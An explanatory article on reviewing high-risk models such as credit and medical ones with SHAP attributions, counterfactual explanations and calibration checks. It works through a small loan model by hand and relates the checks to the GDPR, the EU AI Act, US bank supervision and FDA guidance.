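# Testing high-risk models with SHAP attributions, counterfactual explanations and calibration checks

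## What the three checks ask of a model

A high-risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. (The European Union's AI Act defines "high-risk" separately, as a legal category.) Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient has a disease, public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and employers to sort job applicants. Many of these models are too complex to read directly. A random forest, for example, may combine the votes of a thousand decision trees, too many for anyone to follow at once. Reviewers therefore test the model by feeding it cases and studying the results.

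Three checks are common in this kind of review. SHAP attributions divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. Counterfactual explanations identify a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Both are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. Calibration checks instead compare the model's probabilities with what later happened.

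### From features to a decision

A model's inputs, such as income, age or blood pressure, are called features. Usually, a trained function turns a person's features into a score, often a probability, and a threshold turns the score into a decision (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*).

A small loan model illustrates both steps. Its three features are each 0 or 1: L for low income, D for high debt and M for a recent missed payment.

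Predicted default risk = 0.05 + 0.10L + 0.10D + 0.05M + 0.20DM

The last term adds 0.20 only when high debt and a missed payment occur together. No real lender would use a model this small, but anyone can calculate its output by hand and compare each check's result with the formula.

The threshold depends on how much the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 22 and a default costs it 78. If p is the risk of default, lending earns 22(1 − p) − 78p = 22 − 100p on average. Refusing earns nothing, so the bank lends when p is below 0.22 and refuses when it is above.

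| Low income (L) | High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Predicted risk | Average gain from lending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 17 | lend |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 12 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 7 | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 7 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | −18 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −28 | refuse |

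The bank refuses the applicant in the sixth row, even though she will probably repay, because one default wipes out the profit on more than three good loans. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly shows that a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also explains that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, which is why refusal counts as zero in both cases here.

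This threshold counts only the bank's money, not the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. In medicine, the consequences for the patient are harder to leave out. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that thresholds there should be based on medical consequences rather than chosen to optimize a statistic. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the same risk estimate could lead to quite different treatment.

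### Why accuracy on held-out data does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning cases they kept back from training, and report how often it was right. One problem with this number is that it counts all errors equally. Suppose 800 people apply to the bank, a hundred from each row of the table, and the model has their risks exactly right, so that 180 would default. If the bank lent to everyone, it would be right about 620 people, an accuracy of 77.5%, and would make a loss of 400. If it used the 0.22 threshold, it would be right about only 550 people, or 69%, but would earn 4,500.

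Held-out data can also share the flaws of the training data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a classifier that separated real news from fake with 99% accuracy. Much of its success came from publishers' house style. Newswire conventions marked an article as real, while embedded media and image credits marked it as fake. House style was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. Many people recommend testing on later articles as more realistic, but this did not expose the shortcut because house style hardly changed over the two years of data. The decision rule became unusable only when the topics changed.

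Several models can also be about equally accurate and still treat the same person differently, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features, so accuracy alone cannot justify choosing one of them.

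Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, showed how much this can matter to a patient. They built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, using the same six features from 6,087 people with suspicious symptoms. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. AUC here is the chance that a random patient with a clot scores higher than a random patient without one. But one patient's estimated risk was 0 from a random forest, about 1% from a neural network and from ordinary logistic regression, 2.8% from a slightly different form of logistic regression, and 10% from a support vector machine. At the decision threshold of 2%, two of the models would have flagged this patient and three would not.

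Some of that disagreement came from the random forest and the support vector machine, whose probabilities were clearly inaccurate. But the neural network and ordinary logistic regression also disagreed, even though both were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.84. At the 2% threshold, the neural network caught 82% of clots and logistic regression caught 98%. Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, so these figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

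### The question behind each check

The applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment scores 0.50. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average prediction is 0.225, and her score is 0.275 above it. SHAP divides this difference among the features, giving each a number called its SHAP value, and the values add up to 0.275. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the values as explaining how to get from the prediction one would make knowing no features to the prediction for this case. The average depends on the reference cases, known as the background data, so a different set of reference applicants can give the same woman different SHAP values.

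A counterfactual explanation serves a more practical purpose by showing what change would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender who rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. By their definition, all other features stay constant, and the best counterfactual is the smallest change that works. For the applicant with a risk of 0.50, changing high debt to low debt would reduce the risk to 0.20, and the bank would lend. Removing only the missed payment would reduce it to 0.25, and raising only her income would reduce it to 0.40, both still above the threshold.

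Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Getting a better decision requires recourse, a change the person can make. For example, a borrower may be able to pay down her debt, and although she cannot undo a missed payment, she can wait until it is no longer recent.

A calibration check tests whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the applicants who score 0.50 will default. Because a single applicant either defaults or does not, the check needs a group of people with similar scores and a record of what happened to them. That record can be hard to get, since a bank that refuses everyone above 0.22 never finds out how many of its 0.50 applicants would have repaid.

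Of the three checks, only calibration needs outcomes. Suppose that applicants with all three problems actually default 25% of the time, not 50%. The SHAP values and counterfactuals for the woman at 0.50 would not change, because both come from the formula and applicants' features. (SHAP's background data often come from real people, but the method uses their features, not their repayment records.) The calibration check would show that her risk is half what the model predicts.

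Wachter and colleagues, who invented counterfactual explanations, write that a counterfactual describes what the model "believes", and that those beliefs "need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that the trust would vanish if the person had a different birthday, but this doesn't show whether Capricorns are trustworthy. Günther and colleagues give a similar warning about SHAP. A doctor can use it to examine how a heart-disease model behaves, but it is a common mistake to read the values as facts about heart disease.

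Calibration has the opposite limitation. It can show that a model's probabilities are right for a group of people, but not how the model arrived at them, so a model that relies on a shortcut can look well calibrated as long as the shortcut holds. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, therefore ask developers of medical AI to prepare both kinds of evidence before any clinical trial. They add that clinicians tend to treat a certainty score as a sort of explanation. A score of 90% gives no reasons for the prediction, though, and adding reasons would not make the score correct.

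### Good ranking, bad probabilities

People often use AUC as the main measure of a model's quality, but a model with a high AUC can still give unreliable probabilities. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Among the 800 loan applicants above, the AUC is about 0.72.

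Halving every prediction, so that 0.50 becomes 0.25 and 0.40 becomes 0.20, leaves the ranking and the AUC of 0.72 unchanged. But the model now predicts 90 defaults when 180 people would default. If the bank keeps its threshold of 0.22, it will refuse only the applicants with all three problems. It will lose 1,800 on loans to the hundred people whose true risk is 0.40 and 300 on loans to the hundred whose true risk is 0.25, so its profit will fall from 4,500 to 2,400. The bank could correct for this by halving its threshold too, but it would need data on outcomes to discover the error.

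*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses two British models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham was marginally better at ranking than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

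A model can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish applicants who will default from those who won't. If a model gave all 800 loan applicants the average risk of 0.225, its calibration would be good, since 22.5% of them default, but its AUC would be 0.5. It would also be useless to the bank, which would refuse everybody.

Reports on medical models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for cardiac surgery. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good ranking and good calibration don't show that a model is ready to support decisions, because neither measure accounts for the consequences of the model's errors.

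### Where the checks came from

Calibration is the oldest of the three checks and comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists were already discussing in 1906 how to express their confidence in numbers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. He also compared 85 forecasts of rain with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster's numbers were informative but needed adjusting.

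SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to assess a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). He later described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*). At least three methods had already applied the idea to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee brought them together with other attribution methods in 2017 and named the result SHAP.

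Counterfactual explanations in their present form date from the same year and began as a legal proposal. Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could give anyway, without revealing how their models work.

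## What laws and supervisors require to be shown

The main EU and US rules on high-risk models set broad duties, such as giving a "meaningful" explanation or reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without requiring SHAP, counterfactual explanations or calibration tests by name. To check a model against such a duty, a reviewer first has to restate it as a claim that a test could refute. For example, a reviewer can replace "the system is transparent", which is too vague to test, with "if this applicant's debt had been low, the bank would have lent", and test that quickly by changing one input and running the model again.

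### Explaining an automated decision under the GDPR

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a binding right to an explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had disputed in 2017.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

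The Court ruled that people subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough to help them contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, and it left the Austrian court to decide whether one would be enough.

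The Austrian court had also asked whether CK was entitled to know how much each variable influenced her rating, which is close to what SHAP calculates. The Court of Justice did not require this. A company could still use SHAP values to prepare its explanation, but a table of decimals for fifty features might well fail the intelligibility test.

Because of the word "actually", a reviewer can check whether an explanation is true. In CK's case the explanation was inconsistent with the refusal, and the Court said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it had sent her. In the example of the loan applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment, the bank could truthfully tell her that low debt would have got her the loan. If it told her the same about a higher income, a reviewer could find the mistake by rerunning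 the model. The reviewer needs the version of the model that made the decision, because a retrained one may give a different answer.

CK had no such access. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. Companies often object that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court held that companies that object on these grounds must give the material to the regulator or a court, which will decide how much the person may see.

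The ruling does not require the score to be a good prediction, although CK had a separate right to check that the data about her were correct.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs among its examples of high-risk uses. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a scoring model.

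*Article 13* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", any capability to provide information that helps explain an output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several of these requirements.

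Calibration also matters for interpreting outputs. If the instructions describe the loan model's score as a risk of default, a loan officer can read it that way only if the model is well calibrated.

*Article 14*, in the Commission's edition, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article refers to "interpretation tools", so SHAP could help meet the requirement. But giving a loan officer a SHAP chart does not prove that she can spot a wrong score. To test that, a reviewer could plant errors in a set of cases and compare how many the officers catch with and without the chart.

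*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's edition, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics, but the article does not specify which ones. A provider could therefore report only AUC, which does not measure calibration, so a reviewer who cares about the probabilities has to ask for calibration separately.

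The article is similarly open-ended on robustness, requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside or around them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets this as resilience against disruptions to performance and compares the legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help those writing technical standards. For the loan model, a testable version of this requirement might be that its calibration error stays within a stated limit next year, or at a branch that supplied no training data. Providers of systems that keep learning must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. This could happen if a loan model learned only from applicants it had approved.

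*Article 86*, also in the Commission's edition, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the full wording reproduced in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

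Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, unlike the right CK relied on, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer looked at the model's score and then refused her. An accurate account of the score might not explain that refusal, because the officer may have considered other things. To assess the model's role, the reviewer would need to compare scores with final decisions. If officers followed the model in 99 cases out of 100, the bank would struggle to describe that role as minor.

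### When the AI Act applies

Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems classified as high-risk because they belong to regulated products, including many medical devices.

One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards, which fill in the technical details of the law, are late. Regulators presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the requirements they cover. Without them, providers have no agreed way to show that a model's accuracy is "appropriate". Enforcement is also behind schedule. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that several member states had not yet appointed their supervisory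 authorities.

The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right to an explanation under that article has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. Its practical effect is unclear for now, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

The Act's high-risk rules will also generally exempt systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting Articles 13 to 15, but it would still have to give its customers explanations under the GDPR.

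### US bank supervision

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two main US banking regulators jointly replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance comes closer than the AI Act to describing actual checks. Under "conceptual soundness", reviewers examine a model's design, assumptions and data. If evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, they can use "interpretability measures", and SHAP would be one, or compare it with other models. Under "outcomes analysis", they compare the model's outputs with what happened. For a model that predicts probabilities, a calibration check is a natural way to do this. The bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if errors persist beyond the limits it has set.

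In the loan example, the bank lends to 500 of its 800 applicants and expects 65 of those borrowers to default. If 100 defaulted, outcomes analysis would reveal a problem, but the bank would still learn nothing from it about the 300 applicants it refused.

The guidance is mainly about risk to the bank, not to those 300. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples include financial losses and errors in a bank's reports. A model that wrongly refused many good applicants could seriously harm them while costing the bank little.

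The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they may still act if poor management of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI. The OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models on the same day, in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It added that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

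Banks often buy models without receiving the code or training data. SR 26-2 still advises them to understand how a purchased model works and to compare its outputs with outcomes. A bank can check calibration from its own records, and it can test a counterfactual if the vendor lets it submit altered cases.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "Your score was too low" is not enough. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders using complex algorithms are not excused. The circular interprets the regulation's existing requirement, so lenders would owe applicants these reasons even without the circular.

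The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a credit-scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. The choice between these averages resembles the choice of background data in SHAP, and it can change the reasons.

The applicant with low income, high debt and no missed payment has a risk of 0.25, which is just too high to qualify. Half of all applicants have higher incomes, so both her income and her debt count against her when she is compared with the whole group. The applicants who only just qualify, with a risk of 0.20, all have low incomes too, so only her debt counts against her when she is compared with them. A reviewer therefore needs to know which group the lender used before deciding whether its reasons are accurate.

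The commentary does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could list her debt as a reason without telling her how much she would have to pay off. The notice would then be less useful than a good counterfactual explanation if she planned to apply again.

### Medical devices

For medical models, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued two sets of guiding principles with Canadian and British regulators. The 2021 principles recommend testing models on data independent of the training data, under clinically relevant conditions and with attention to important groups of patients. The 2024 principles recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, where available, its logic. Both sets are advisory, and neither specifies an explanation method or performance metric.

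US law also exempts some software for advising clinicians from medical device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A SHAP chart could supply only part of that basis because it describes the model rather than the disease.

### Duties as testable claims

The claims below are examples for a reviewer to adapt. Passing a test supports the case that a model complies, but courts and regulators decide whether it does.

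| Source | Duty | Claim that a test could refute | Relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Making the change named in the explanation reverses the decision | Counterfactual, rerun on the model that made the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Let deployers interpret outputs | About 25% of cases scored 0.25 have the outcome | Calibration |
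| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable effective human oversight | Staff catch more planted errors with the explanation than without it | Experiment with users |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Maintain appropriate accuracy and robustness | AUC and calibration stay within declared limits at new sites and in later years | AUC and calibration, repeated over time |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Staff depart from the model's recommendation as often as the deployer says | Comparison of scores with final decisions; SHAP or counterfactuals for the score |
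| SR 26-2, conceptual soundness (advisory) | Examine the model's design and assumptions | No feature that reviewers consider irrelevant has a large influence on predictions | SHAP |
| SR 26-2, outcomes analysis (advisory) | Compare outputs with real outcomes | Defaults among approved borrowers stay within the bank's limits | Calibration |
| Regulation B | Give the principal reasons for refusing credit | The stated reasons contributed most to the refusal, compared with a named group | SHAP with that group as background data |
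| FDA guiding principles (advisory) | Test in clinically relevant conditions | Predicted risks match outcomes in each important patient group | Calibration by group |

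## Computing SHAP values

Someone guessing an applicant's score could start at the average prediction and adjust the guess as her features are revealed one at a time. The SHAP value of her high debt is the change in the guess when her debt is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

This procedure doesn't specify how to guess the model's output while some features are still unknown, or how to average when a model has too many features to try every order. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, found 24 algorithms that differ in how they handle these two problems, so "the SHAP values" of a prediction can mean several different sets of numbers.

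### The formula and its axioms

Call a set of known features a coalition, and let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in coalition S are known. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = sum, over every coalition S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, this weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one other feature, and 1/3 when S contains both. The second bracket is the change in the model's prediction when i is added to S.

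Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing out the total that satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
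- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two. For a model that adds up many trees, software can therefore explain each tree separately and add the results.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula in a different way. Their key condition, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before.

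These axioms are about v, not the model itself. Most of the disagreements below arise because the axioms do not say how to calculate v.

### One applicant by hand

The first section treated all eight kinds of loan applicant as equally common. Suppose instead that 40% of applicants have a low income, 50% have high debt and 20% have recently missed a payment, and that the three are independent. The average prediction is then 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.17. The applicant with all three problems scores 0.50, so that applicant's SHAP values must add up to the difference, 0.33.

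The table gives v for every coalition. The last column shows how much of v comes from 0.20DM, the joint term for debt and a missed payment.

| Known about her | Average prediction, v | Part from the DM term |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| L | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| M | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| L and D | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| L and M | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| D and M | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| L, D and M | 0.50 | 0.20 |

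Low income raises the prediction by 0.06 whatever else is known, so its SHAP value is 0.06. High debt raises it by 0.07 if the missed payment is still unknown and by 0.15 if it is known. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so debt's SHAP value is the average, 0.11. By the same reasoning, the missed payment adds 0.12 or 0.20, so its SHAP value is 0.16. The three values add up to 0.33.

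The DM term accounts for 0.18 of this total, the difference between 0.20 for this applicant and 0.02 on average. If we learn about the debt first, the term's average rises from 0.02 to 0.04, and the missed payment then raises it to 0.20. If we learn about the missed payment first, the average rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the debt adds the other 0.10. Debt's share is the average of 0.02 and 0.10, which is 0.06, and the missed payment's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.16, which is 0.12. The missed payment's share is twice as large because missed payments are rarer, so learning about one changes the term's average more. This is also why the missed payment has the largest SHAP value overall, although its own coefficient is the smallest of the three.

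People seem to find this way of splitting a joint effect natural, at least in very simple cases. *Explainable AI for Trees*, the 2019 paper behind the TreeSHAP algorithm described below, reports an experiment in which 33 people divided the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. In some versions, having both fever and cough added extra points. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley values in all twelve cases.

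### Filling in the missing features

To calculate v for a coalition, the software has to fill in values for the features outside it. Interventional SHAP draws these values from the background data regardless of the values in the coalition. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who have the same values for the coalition's features. (Some papers call these "marginal" and "observational" SHAP.) The two methods agree when features are independent, as they are in the example above.

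Real features are rarely independent. Suppose that 18% of applicants have both high debt and a missed payment, rather than the 10% expected if the two were independent, while income stays unrelated to either. The average prediction rises to 0.186, so the SHAP values must sum to 0.314.

| Known about her | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.28 |
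| M | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| D and M | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The table leaves out income, which still adds 0.06 to every row. The two methods disagree most in the row for M. Of the applicants who have missed a payment, 90% also have high debt. Conditional SHAP uses this 90%, so once the missed payment is known, confirming the high debt adds only 0.03. Interventional SHAP still uses a 50% chance of high debt, so confirming it adds 0.15.

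As a result, interventional SHAP gives debt 0.102 and the missed payment 0.152, while conditional SHAP gives them 0.062 and 0.192. The model, the applicant and the population are the same in both calculations.

The two methods differ most for a feature the model does not use. Suppose the bank's records contain an exact copy of the low-income column, and the model ignores the copy. Interventional SHAP gives the original column 0.06 and the copy zero. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.03, because both columns reveal the applicant's income equally well. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue that conditional SHAP is a mistake.

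### The dispute over which version to use

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the fact that a model's inputs cause its output. Entering a different debt does not change the entry for missed payments, even if the two are linked in people's lives. They argue that to measure the effect of one input, one should set its value and let the others vary as they normally would, as interventional SHAP does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional averages. They found these hard to compute and approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which Janzing and colleagues consider the right calculation.

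The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it tests the model on cases that rarely or never occur. In the correlated population above, only 10% of applicants with a missed payment have low debt, but half of the cases that interventional SHAP uses for the M row have low debt. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a medical example, a patient with anaemia whose red blood cell level is normal. A model has had little or no training on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

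*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how conditional SHAP can give every feature equal credit, no matter how the model works. This happens when no one else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, such as her income. Any single feature is then enough to identify her, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives each feature an equal share. Software can avoid this by counting people with similar values as matches, but the results then depend on how similar the values have to be.

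"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" tests conditional SHAP on data from 442 diabetes patients. The linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven as well. The paper warns that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it ignores. It also argues that the uniqueness proof for Shapley values is meaningless in practice because there are so many versions of them. It proposes comparing each case with one explicitly chosen reference case.

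Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed because their model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in output from resetting that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that interventional SHAP reflects how the model computes its output, but it does not show that applicants could make those changes.

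Their other experiment favoured conditional SHAP. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model trained on such data tends to rely on one gene from a group that vary together, and it may be the wrong one. Conditional SHAP divided the attribution among the genes in the group, so it recovered more of the 40.

Interventional SHAP is usually the better choice for reviewing a loan or benefits model, because it shows what the model did. Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model never used, such as a second income column that is correlated with the one it did use. A bank that gave that second column as a reason for refusal would be wrong. Conditional SHAP suits questions about the data, such as which features carry information about one another.

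Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional SHAP values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, object to averaging predictions at all, because it can give a value of zero to a feature that determines the prediction by itself.

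### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works with any model that a reviewer can run, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It has three steps:

1. Choose a set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the applicant's values for the known features, fill in the rest from the background cases, and average the model's predictions.
3. Find the set of values, one per feature, whose sums come closest to these averages. This is a weighted linear regression, with the condition that all the values together add up to the prediction minus the average.

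The weight of a coalition with k of the n features is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes every coalition. For a model with ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. For the three-feature loan model, the six coalitions with one or two features all have the same weight.

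In the independent population, the regression returns 0.06, 0.11 and 0.16, as before. The fit is not perfect, because three separate numbers cannot reproduce an effect that requires debt and a missed payment together. For debt alone, the regression gives 0.17 + 0.11 = 0.28, but the true average is 0.24. Three other coalitions are also off by 0.04.

Despite its conditional definition, KernelSHAP is interventional in practice, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out.

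The number of coalitions doubles with each feature. Three features make 8 coalitions, 20 make about a million, and 30 make more than a billion. Each coalition also needs one prediction per background case, so explaining one applicant with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background cases takes 200,000 predictions. KernelSHAP therefore usually samples coalitions, which introduces random error.

The size of such errors is easiest to see in Shapley sampling, an older method that draws random orders of the features instead of fitting a regression. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes both methods. In the loan example, each random order gives debt a value of either 0.07 or 0.15. After 100 orders, the average is typically within about 0.004 of the correct value, 0.11. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes 10,000 orders.

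*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes two ways to make KernelSHAP more accurate with the same number of samples. For each coalition drawn, paired sampling also includes the coalition of all the other features. Sampling without replacement avoids drawing the same coalition twice, which matters most for models with few features. With replacement, six draws from the loan model's six middle coalitions would include all of them only 1.5% of the time.

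KernelSHAP forces its values to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate. A better check is to run it several times with different random seeds and see how much the values vary. Getting stable values can take a lot of computation. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that methods like KernelSHAP would have needed almost two days of processor time.

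### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP works only on models made of decision trees, but it avoids sampling coalitions. In its original form, it calculates v for a coalition by following the applicant down each tree. It takes her branch at splits on known features and both branches at splits on unknown ones, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way.

Computing the model's expected output separately for every coalition of features would take time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M here the number of features. TreeSHAP instead sends all the coalitions down each tree at once. It tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that reaches each leaf, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on coalition size. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For 30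 features and trees six levels deep, it replaces the factor M × 2^M, about 32 billion, with D², which is 36.

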